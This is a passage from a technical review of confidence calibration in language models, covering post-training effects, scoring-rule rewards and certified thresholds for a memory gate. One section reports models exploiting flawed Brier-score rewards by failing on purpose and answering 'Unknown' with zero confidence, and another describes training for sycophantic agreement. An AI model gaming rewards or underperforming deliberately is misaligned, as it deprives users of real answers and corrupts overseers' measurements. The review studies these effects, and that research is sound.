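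$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and the right-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$.

The collapse can be reproduced with the formula for the best policy. Developers commonly fit rewards so that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds of a person preferring the first. If 70% of people prefer it, the difference is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, training with $\beta = 1$ gives the preferred answer a probability of exactly 70%. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability is 84%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 99.98%.

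Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. Reward models, which stand in for human judges during training, may be a second cause. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite research showing that these models often gave higher scores to confident responses, regardless of whether they were correct.

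### Rewards for right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judges with an automatic check, such as comparing the final number in a solution with the known answer. The expected reward is then simply the probability of a correct response:

$$J = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y\mid x)$$

A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0, whether the model states a confidence of 51% or 99%, so stated confidence gets no direct feedback. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer receives the same reward as an error, so the best strategy is to answer every question.

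Token probabilities do get feedback, because the reward is highest when all the probability is on correct responses. That does no harm on questions the model has learned to answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, locate the problem in new questions. A small change to a question barely moves the model's probabilities but may change the right answer, so the model can stay close to certainty while being wrong. (They also claim that the best policy must put all its probability on a single response. This is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward.)

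### Models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured calibration over the probabilities of all four options. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it raised ECE from 0.062 to 0.193. Putting the question in the chat format that assistants normally use raised ECE further, to 0.220. The increase varied widely between models. With the chat format, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

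Asking the models for a percentage did not avoid the problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option in turn, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. This appears to reverse what Tian and colleagues found in 2023, though the test is harsh on stated confidence. Three of every four options are false, and separately stated percentages, unlike the token probabilities of the four options, don't have to add up to 100%. A gate that asks a model to rate claims one at a time faces much the same conditions.

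These comparisons show the effect of post-training as a whole. To separate the methods, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, and DPO on the same 35,000 examples. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to a question and rewards each relative to the group, here for being correct. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The confidence score was the answer's share of the probability among the allowed labels or, for open-ended questions, a yes-or-no version of P(True). The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

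| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, although Xie and colleagues conclude that both methods degraded confidence. They attribute the drop to accuracy rising while confidence stayed near its maximum, which narrows the gap between the two without making the confidence score any better at finding errors. AUROC supports this explanation, since it barely moved under GRPO and fell under DPO.

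Xie and colleagues sorted the GRPO model's answers to common-sense questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 54% to 98%. The model still ranked its answers fairly well, but the differences in confidence were too small for a gate with any ordinary threshold to use.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B had gone through GRPO before the experiment started, so the model in the first row of the table already had distorted confidence. In the DPO pairs, the rejected answer was a random wrong label, or an empty string for open-ended questions, rather than an answer that people had judged worse.

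Ma and colleagues measured the effect of RLVR more directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on mathematics problems, then tested it on five sets of competition problems. ECE can fall simply because accuracy improves, so they also report a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
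|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

As defined, the positive error is part of the ECE, so it cannot exceed it. Some of the values do, so they are presumably averages over only the overconfident bins. If so, the average excess in token-level confidence grew from 31 to 36 points, while the excess in stated confidence shrank. Both signals got worse at ranking answers, and the AUROC of stated confidence ended close to chance. After this training, a gate that used stated confidence would have looked better calibrated but been worse at telling true answers from false ones.

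Rewarding agreement with the user did not clearly harm calibration in one experiment, although it ought to do more damage because it can reward false answers. Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (permutation test, p = 0.38).

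The weak result doesn't rule out that sycophancy distorts confidence either. Qwen3-8B already corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training, and the training was short. Part of the reward was also for confident language, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer letters, so the test may have missed a change in stated confidence.

### A model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models assign higher confidence to an answer when they appear to have given it themselves. They showed each model a question, placed the same possible answer either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

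Confidence was higher for answers presented as the model's own, with all six models and all three ways of asking. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". Individual differences ranged from 1.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B, percentage) to 46.1 (Qwen3 30B, verbal rating).

A gate that handles both the model's conclusions and users' claims would therefore accept the model's mistakes more readily than users' mistakes. A simple fix is to change the prompt so that it presents every candidate as if the user had written it. In the experiment, this lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the model was asked. But only a quarter of the answers shown were true, so anything that lowered confidence would have improved ECE, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report whether ranking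 improved. An operator who changes the prompt would also have to choose the threshold again.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a repair

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration because of its loss, $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$. If 60% of a large set of similar questions have the answer A, the average loss over the set is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 60%. Raising that probability to 92% reduces the loss on the questions whose answer is A, but increases the total loss on the other 40% by more.

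Xiao and colleagues applied this to four models of 7 to 8 billion weights that had already gone through preference training. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions in general knowledge, medicine and elementary science. The test on unfamiliar questions is ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions that Phalod also used.

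| Model | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | Accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.069 | 78.1% → 80.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.033 | 52.3% → 61.7% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.023 | 66.4% → 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.042 | 75.7% → 78.6% |

Xiao and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers and slightly increased confidence in right ones. The models also kept most of the improvement from preference training, as measured by how often another model preferred their responses. The gains on ARC-Challenge are encouraging, but that benchmark is also multiple choice, so it is only partly unfamiliar. For two of the four models, simply rescaling the scores after training gave a slightly lower ECE on ARC-Challenge than the method did.

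More training of this kind eventually worsens calibration. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the question text. Accuracy on familiar subjects rose much further, from 62% to 83% for the Llama model, but ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues explain this by a critical level of accuracy, up to which a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy and beyond which the two conflict. The penalty would be useless on its own, because it drove a model towards random guessing, which is perfectly calibrated at 25%.

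Xie and colleagues propose supervised fine-tuning as a last step after reinforcement learning. The second row of their table shows higher accuracy than the starting model, much better ranking and an ECE of 0.034. On the common-sense questions, the average confidence of the ten groups ranged from 0.46 to 1.00. Among the more confident half of the answers, 2.3% were wrong, whereas under GRPO, 16% of answers were wrong in the nine groups with an average confidence of 1.000.

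Supervised fine-tuning made the confidence threshold matter much more in a system built by Xie and colleagues. The system looked up a document whenever confidence in a trivia answer fell below the threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because almost no answers had a confidence in between. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

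Accuracy after fine-tuning depends on the training text. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the worked solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. All seven benchmarks supplied training examples, so the experiment gives no evidence about unfamiliar data. If a model keeps learning through reinforcement, each new round could also push its confidence back towards the extremes, and the operator would have to repeat the repair.

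### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward the confidence itself. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a minus sign it becomes a reward. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

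$$E(c,p) = -p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = 2p(1-c) - 2(1-p)c = 2(p-c)$$

The expected reward is highest at $c = p$, and any other value of $c$ lowers it by $(c-p)^2$. In the two-answer example, a model that states 60% for the first answer has an expected reward of −0.24, and one that states 92% has an expected reward of −0.34.

Some sensible-looking penalties aren't proper scoring rules. If the penalty is the distance $|c - \text{outcome}|$, a model that is right 60% of the time minimizes its expected penalty by stating 100% confidence. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push it towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

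### Reward schemes that models exploited

The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. If the model reports its true probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving a useless answer with a confidence of 0.

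Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which reward schemes are safe. Suppose an answer given with confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ if it is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. The scheme has to be a proper scoring rule, and the expected reward of a model that reports its confidence honestly must not fall as its chance of being right goes up. The second condition means that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. The Brier score alone fails this condition whenever $c$ is below one half.

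Adding 1 for a correct answer closes the loophole. An honest model can then expect

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which always increases with $p$. The balance between the two parts is delicate, though. If the Brier part counts double, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative for every question that the model has less than an even chance of answering. On those questions it does better to fail on purpose, with a confidence of 0, and collect a reward of 0.

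Models learned to exploit these loopholes in practice. Tan and colleagues used different rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on questions that require combining several documents. They randomly removed two of the documents. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
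| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

With the double Brier score, the relative loss was largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, a model with an exploitable reward might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but had hardly any effect on another, so models don't always learn to exploit a loophole in the reward.

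The safe schemes can differ in whether they punish overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 60%, stating 92% lowers the expected reward almost four times as much as stating 28%, whereas the Brier score penalizes both equally. This suits a gate, where false writes tend to be the more harmful mistake. The models trained this way were generally less overconfident, but on the harder mathematics set their accuracy on easy problems was 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward.

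Guo and colleagues give the clearest figures for confident errors. Their reward is $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's confidence. This equals correctness plus a Brier-score reward. On factual questions, the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. (The paper gives both 34.9% and 3.2% for confidence above 0.5, and these can't easily both be right.) Across five benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036 and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. Supervised training on confidence labels also removed most confident errors, but it lowered the share of correct answers to between 21% and 22%.

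In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker into its reasoning wherever it was unsure. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but better formatting may explain part of that gain, since the original model ended only 59% of its responses with the required answer line. A gate could use the marker to hold back a claim before the model builds on it, though about four in ten errors would still be unmarked.

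### Separating the reasoning from the confidence

Findings differ on whether rewards of this kind reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues found little or no loss with the combined reward on most of their data, and Guo and colleagues found a small gain. Ma and colleagues found a loss. On one set of competition problems, accuracy was 32.8% with the combined reward and 40.0% for ordinary GRPO with stated confidence.

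Ma and colleagues argue that training for correctness and training for calibration conflict whenever a model is overconfident. More confident responses are also more often correct, so training that lowers average confidence by making confident responses rarer also makes correct ones rarer. To avoid this, they split each response into two parts. They reward the reasoning and answer for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and each reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens in its own part.

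The calibration target combines the correctness of the individual answer with the share of correct answers among eight samples for the same question. The share is less noisy, with one eighth the variance of a single outcome. Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, this method reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. Its positive calibration error was 0.126, compared with 0.363 for stated confidence under ordinary GRPO. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258.

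The advantage over the combined reward is smaller than it first appears. That reward reached 56.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.139 on the same benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO drops from 60.4% to 57.4% when the model has to state a confidence, so most of the combined reward's apparent loss of accuracy may come from having to state one. Tan and colleagues also object that Ma and colleagues' calibration reward, which uses plain distance from the target, is not a proper scoring rule. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, a model that is right 60% of the time and can't tell which answers are right does best by stating 80%. The measured calibration was still good. Ma and colleagues got similar results on programming problems, but they trained a separate model for them, so they did not test whether calibration learned on mathematics carries over to another subject.

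### Training a model to state its internal signal

Xi and colleagues ran the most thorough test on unfamiliar data. They used 10,000 trivia questions to train a probe like the one Phillips and colleagues used, but on a reasoning model's internal activity just before the answer. On three other sets of factual questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.542, while the probe's ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.078.

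A probe needs access to the model's internals, which many providers don't offer, so Xi and colleagues used theirs to edit the confidence numbers in training data. For example, the model was asked for the first British city to be a European City of Culture and answered York, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York a score of 0.665, so the software replaced 85 with 66 throughout the response and left everything else alone, including the wrong answer. A second model then discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of these responses.

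| Model and confidence source | ECE, trivia | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-14B, retrained | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Ministral-3-8B, original | 0.247 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Ministral-3-8B, retrained | 0.029 | 0.140 | 0.783 |

Accuracy rose by about two points on the unfamiliar questions because training started again from the base model. The same training with unedited numbers gave the same accuracy and an ECE of 0.522, so editing the numbers did not cause the gain.

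An alternative label is the share of correct answers among the model's own samples. This label estimated the model's chance of answering each training question correctly more accurately, but it produced a worse-calibrated student, with an ECE of 0.227 on unfamiliar questions for Qwen3-14B. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report only what its internal state already encodes, and that it can only memorise the rest of the label question by question, which doesn't help with new questions.

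ConfTuner, which trains only the final confidence figure with a form of the Brier score, came close. On the unfamiliar questions its ECE was 0.125, and its ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.815. But some responses also gave a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final figure differed from it by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% with the probe's labels. A gate that uses both the reasoning and the final figure would need a rule for choosing between them.

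Even the repaired signal mostly measures whether the model knows the subject. The probe ranked correct answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of only about 0.65, so it would be little help in choosing between 2012 and 2015 for Alice's graduation. It still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully, but its values were no longer calibrated, so a threshold set on trivia would not correspond to the same accuracy on mathematics.

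Training a model to report its internal signal can't flag errors that the signal misses, and the errors that remain are the ones the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders and looked at the cases where it chose the same wrong answer every time. Average confidence in those answers was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method they tried, and 0.67 for the probe itself.

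## Choosing a threshold and counting the errors it admits

Even with the best available repairs to the score, the operator must still choose a threshold, and that choice determines how many false claims get in. Engineers studied this choice long before language models existed, under the name selective prediction. A selective predictor can withhold an answer, just as a gate can withhold a write. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for pattern recognition, which is to accept the most probable answer only if its probability reaches a threshold.

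El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the definitions that much of the later work uses. A function $f$ supplies the answer to $X$, and a function $g$ is 1 if the system accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The coverage $\Phi$ and the selective risk $R$ are

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi}$$

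where $Y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, $R$ is the admitted error rate, the share of admitted claims that are false. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that a limit of zero errors can be impossible to meet. Even for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, there are cases in which a system can rule out every error only by rejecting everything.

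A limit above zero is more practical. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user name a tolerable error rate and then search for a threshold that keeps to it with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still classifying almost 60% of the test images. (An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.)

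### The same gate on easy and hard questions

Let $a$ be the share of candidates that are true, $t$ the share of true candidates that the gate admits, and $e$ the error pass rate, which is the share of false candidates that it admits. Then

$$\text{coverage} = at + (1-a)e, \qquad \text{admitted error rate} = \frac{(1-a)e}{at+(1-a)e}$$

Suppose a gate admits 90% of true candidates and 60% of false ones, and 1,000 candidates arrive.

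| True candidates | True writes | False writes | Coverage | Admitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 855 | 30 | 88.5% | 3.4% |
| 900 | 810 | 60 | 87.0% | 6.9% |
| 700 | 630 | 180 | 81.0% | 22.2% |
| 500 | 450 | 300 | 75.0% | 40.0% |

Every row uses the same gate. If an operator sets the threshold on easy questions, where 900 of the 1,000 candidates are true, 6.9% of the writes are false. At the same threshold, 40% are false on questions where the model is right only half the time. Coverage falls only from 87% to 75%, so an operator who monitors it gets little warning of the extra errors.

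The odds show why. Dividing false writes by true writes gives

$$\frac{\text{false writes}}{\text{true writes}} = \frac{1-a}{a}\times\frac{e}{t}$$

The gate affects only the last fraction, which is 2/3 here, so it reduces the candidates' odds of error by a third. It can keep the admitted error rate within 5% only if at least about 93% of the candidates are true. If half are false, a gate that admits 90% of the true candidates can admit at most about 4.7% of the false ones to meet the same limit.

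This example holds $t$ and $e$ fixed, which makes the gate look better than it is if false claims about hard subjects also get higher scores. Measured error pass rates vary widely between models and subjects.

### What the threshold should be

The right threshold depends on how much harm a false write does. Suppose a true write brings a benefit $B$, a false write costs $C$, and discarding a claim brings nothing. For a claim that is true with probability $p$, the expected value of writing it is $pB - (1-p)C$. This is at least zero when

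$$p \ge \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a false write does as much harm as a true one does good, 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm, and 0.99 if it does 99 times as much. A false belief in the weights is harder to find and remove than a line in a notes file, so the same claim may meet the threshold for the notes but not for the training data.

The rule works only if $p$ is the true probability. Suppose $C = 9B$, so the threshold is 0.9, and the model gives 100 claims a confidence of 0.95 when only 80 are true. The gate admits them all. If the confidence were accurate, their net value would be $95B - 5\times 9B = 50B$. It is actually $80B - 20\times 9B = -100B$, so the system would do better to keep none of them. If the score is always 15 percentage points too high, a nominal threshold of 0.9 admits claims with a true probability as low as 0.75. That cutoff would be right only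 if a false write did three times as much harm as a true one does good.

An operator who knows that the score is 15 points too high can raise the threshold to compensate, but this doesn't work when the size of the error varies. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, give an example in which the estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for another. Any single threshold then accepts cases that it should reject, rejects cases that it should accept, or both. They propose a separate threshold for each class, and on remote-sensing images of farmland this gave higher accuracy at the same rejection rate. But they chose the thresholds on the same test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. A memory gate could similarly use separate thresholds for, say, dates and preferences.

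Few operators could put numbers on $B$ and $C$. They can instead set a limit on the admitted error rate and admit as many claims as it allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats this as a separate problem from weighing $B$ against $C$, and the two can have different answers because the limit applies to the average error rate. Suppose 800 claims are each 98% likely to be true and another 200 are each 70% likely. Admitting all 1,000 produces about 76 errors, which is within a limit of 10%. But if $C = 9B$, admitting each of the 200 doubtful claims has an expected value of $-2B$. They fit within the limit only because the other 800 produce so few errors.

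### Rescaling the score

A common remedy for overconfidence is to adjust the score with a function fitted on labelled examples. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides the log-odds by a constant $T$. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. The adjusted scores may match the model's accuracy much better.

The correction doesn't help the gate separate true claims from false ones. If a function $h$ is strictly increasing, then

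$$s \ge \tau \quad\text{exactly when}\quad h(s) \ge h(\tau)$$

A threshold of 0.95 on the old score admits the same claims as a threshold of about 0.81 on the new one. Every combination of $t$ and $e$ that was available before is available afterwards, and no others are. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, rely on the same fact when they convert uncertainty scores into reliability scores, since the conversion changes neither the order of the answers nor the decisions. (A function that gives different scores the same value, as rounding does, can make things worse.)

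Rescaling is still useful for applying the cost rule, which needs real probabilities. If the threshold stays at 0.9, correcting an overconfident score will also keep out some claims that used to pass, but raising the threshold on the original score would keep out the same claims.

As a small exception, temperature scaling can change the order of answers when it works on several options at once and the gate uses the probability of the top one. Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for one question, and 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 for another. The first answer starts with the higher confidence. Setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.49 and the order reverses. This happens because the first answer has two moderately probable alternatives that both gain from the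 flattening, while the second has only one strong alternative. Such reversals mostly affect answers whose scores were already close, so they change the trade-off between coverage and error only slightly.

A better trade-off requires a score that ranks claims better. Lin and Dong compared semantic entropy with word-sequence entropy, a variant that gives more weight to the words that matter most for the meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, the AUROC was 0.691 for semantic entropy and 0.735 for word-sequence entropy. With the same method of choosing a threshold and an error limit of 15%, word-sequence entropy raised coverage from 39.1% to 42.6%.

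### How to certify a threshold

Choosing the loosest threshold that keeps errors within a limit on a hand-checked sample of claims can still admit too many errors on new questions. Lin and Dong tested this method with a limit of 15%, two models and two question sets, repeating each test on 100 random splits of the data. The error rate on new questions exceeded 15% in 61 to 72% of the splits. When many thresholds are compared, a few will look better than they are because the sample happened to contain few of their errors, and this method tends to pick one of those.

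A reliable method has to allow for luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a procedure that works with any confidence score:

1. Collect a calibration set, a sample of the kind of candidates that the gate will meet. Score each one and find out whether it is true.
2. Make a list of possible thresholds before looking at the results. For each threshold, count the candidates that it admits, $n$, and the false ones among them, $k$.
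3. From $k$ and $n$, compute an upper confidence bound on the admitted error rate. The true rate exceeds this bound with a probability of at most $\delta$, often set at 5%.
4. Of the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, use the one that admits the most. If there is none, the score and the sample can't support the limit.

The standard exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the error rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer errors among $n$ claims would have a probability of only $\delta$:

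$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With no errors, this reduces to $(1-r)^n = \delta$. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability that 59 admitted claims were all correct would be $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. So if the threshold was fixed in advance and a check of 59 admitted claims finds no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. A 1% bound requires 299 checked claims with no errors. If one checked claim is wrong, the 5% bound requires 93 claims instead of 59.

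Dong and Shinnou also use a simpler bound, named after Hoeffding:

$$r \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

It is much more conservative at low error rates. When the sample contains no errors, it requires 600 checked acceptances instead of 59 to certify an error rate of at most 5%.

All these numbers assume a single threshold. If the operator tries $K$ thresholds, each has a chance of up to $\delta$ of looking better than it is, so the chance that at least one does can be as high as $K\delta$. Using $\delta/K$ for each bound keeps the total within $\delta$. With 100 thresholds, this raises the number of error-free acceptances needed to certify 5% from 59 to 149. The operator can instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full $\delta$, because the procedure can certify a threshold that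 is too loose only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test.

Dong and Shinnou drop the correction in their experiments and cite this second solution as justification. But their published algorithm tests every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, rather than stopping at the first failure, so their proof does not cover the results they report.

### What certification costs in coverage

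Lin and Dong's comparison shows how much coverage operators give up for reliability. Its ranges cover two models and two question sets, with an error limit of 15%.

| How the threshold was chosen | Coverage | Splits in which errors exceeded 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 50% | 68–93% |
| Error rate in the calibration set | 55.8–66.5% | 61–72% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 42.6–62.1% | 7–14% |
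| Clopper–Pearson bound | 35.4–54.9% | 1–3% |
| Hoeffding bound | 30.1–48.6% | 0–1% |

Lin and Dong's own method adds a small safety margin and requires the calibration errors to stay within the limit at every stricter threshold as well. It admits more than the bounds do, but its guarantee holds only on average and only as the calibration set grows very large. On CoQA, increasing the labelled examples from 100 to 1,500 reduced the share of splits that broke the limit from 26% to 12% and raised coverage from 30.8% to 48.0%.

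A strict error limit often leaves no usable threshold. Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on TriviaQA with semantic entropy as the score. At a limit of 10%, the Clopper–Pearson bound allowed coverage of 52% to nearly 100%, depending on the model. At 5%, coverage was still 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, but for Vicuna-7B the procedure found no usable threshold in 99 of 100 splits. With the Hoeffding bound, it found none in any split for six of the seven models.

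Any such guarantee limits errors as judged by the labels, which may be wrong. For the trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. Such a measure could easily accept 2015 in place of 2012, so a gate certified with such labels could store many wrong dates while its measured error rate stayed within the limit.

A proof that a rule keeps errors within a limit can also be wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule from another paper published earlier that year. For an error limit $\alpha$, the rule adds $1-\alpha$ for each admitted error, subtracts $\alpha$ for each admitted true claim, and takes the loosest threshold at which the total is low enough. The total goes up and down as the threshold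 loosens, so a chance run of true claims can make a bad threshold pass. Wang and colleagues disproved the rule's guarantee by constructing a case with 25 calibration examples and a limit of 20% in which the exact error rate is 20.8%.

The repaired rule starts from a strict threshold certified on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of steps. For Qwen2.5-32B on common-sense questions, with a 20% error limit, loosening the threshold raised coverage from 67.3% to 77.5% and the admitted error rate from 5.4% to 7.8%. The original rule admitted practically everything, and its error rate of 16.0% was also within the limit. The valid guarantee therefore reduced coverage by over a fifth in a case where no filtering was needed to meet the limit. An older certification method, Learn then Test, admitted more than the repaired rule in 51 of 60 comparisons.

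These results also include an example of confident claims offsetting the errors in doubtful ones. Loosening the threshold for Qwen2.5-32B added about 10.3 answers per 100 questions, and 2.4 of them were wrong. The error rate among the added answers was 23%, above the 20% limit, although the overall error rate stayed far below it. If those answers were candidates for memory, the cost rule might well reject the whole batch.

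When a claim falls below the threshold, the gate can keep a vaguer version of it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), the model writes increasingly vague versions of a doubtful claim and rates its confidence in each. The system keeps the most specific version that passes. For example, "Alice graduated in 2015" might become "Alice graduated in the 2010s", which is true even though the original is false.

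Goren and colleagues measured a claim's information by how far it narrows down the possibilities. If $N_c$ of $N$ people fit a description, its information is $1 - \log N_c/\log N$, which is 0.39 for "born in London" and 0.28 for "born in England". They then plotted error against retained information. Across five models, the area under this curve was on average 21% smaller for biographies, and 13% smaller for long answers on other subjects, when claims were made vaguer instead of deleted. To choose the threshold, they used labelled examples to find the lowest threshold for each claim at which the version kept was correct, then took a quantile of these values. Average error was close to the chosen limit, with some variation between runs.

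### When new candidates differ from the calibration set

Every guarantee so far assumes that new candidates resemble the calibration set. Formally, they must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old and new candidates together wouldn't change their joint probability. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when this condition fails. It used a form of conformal risk control, a family of methods that set thresholds from labelled examples without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The risk limit was 10%, with a 5% allowed chance of exceeding it.

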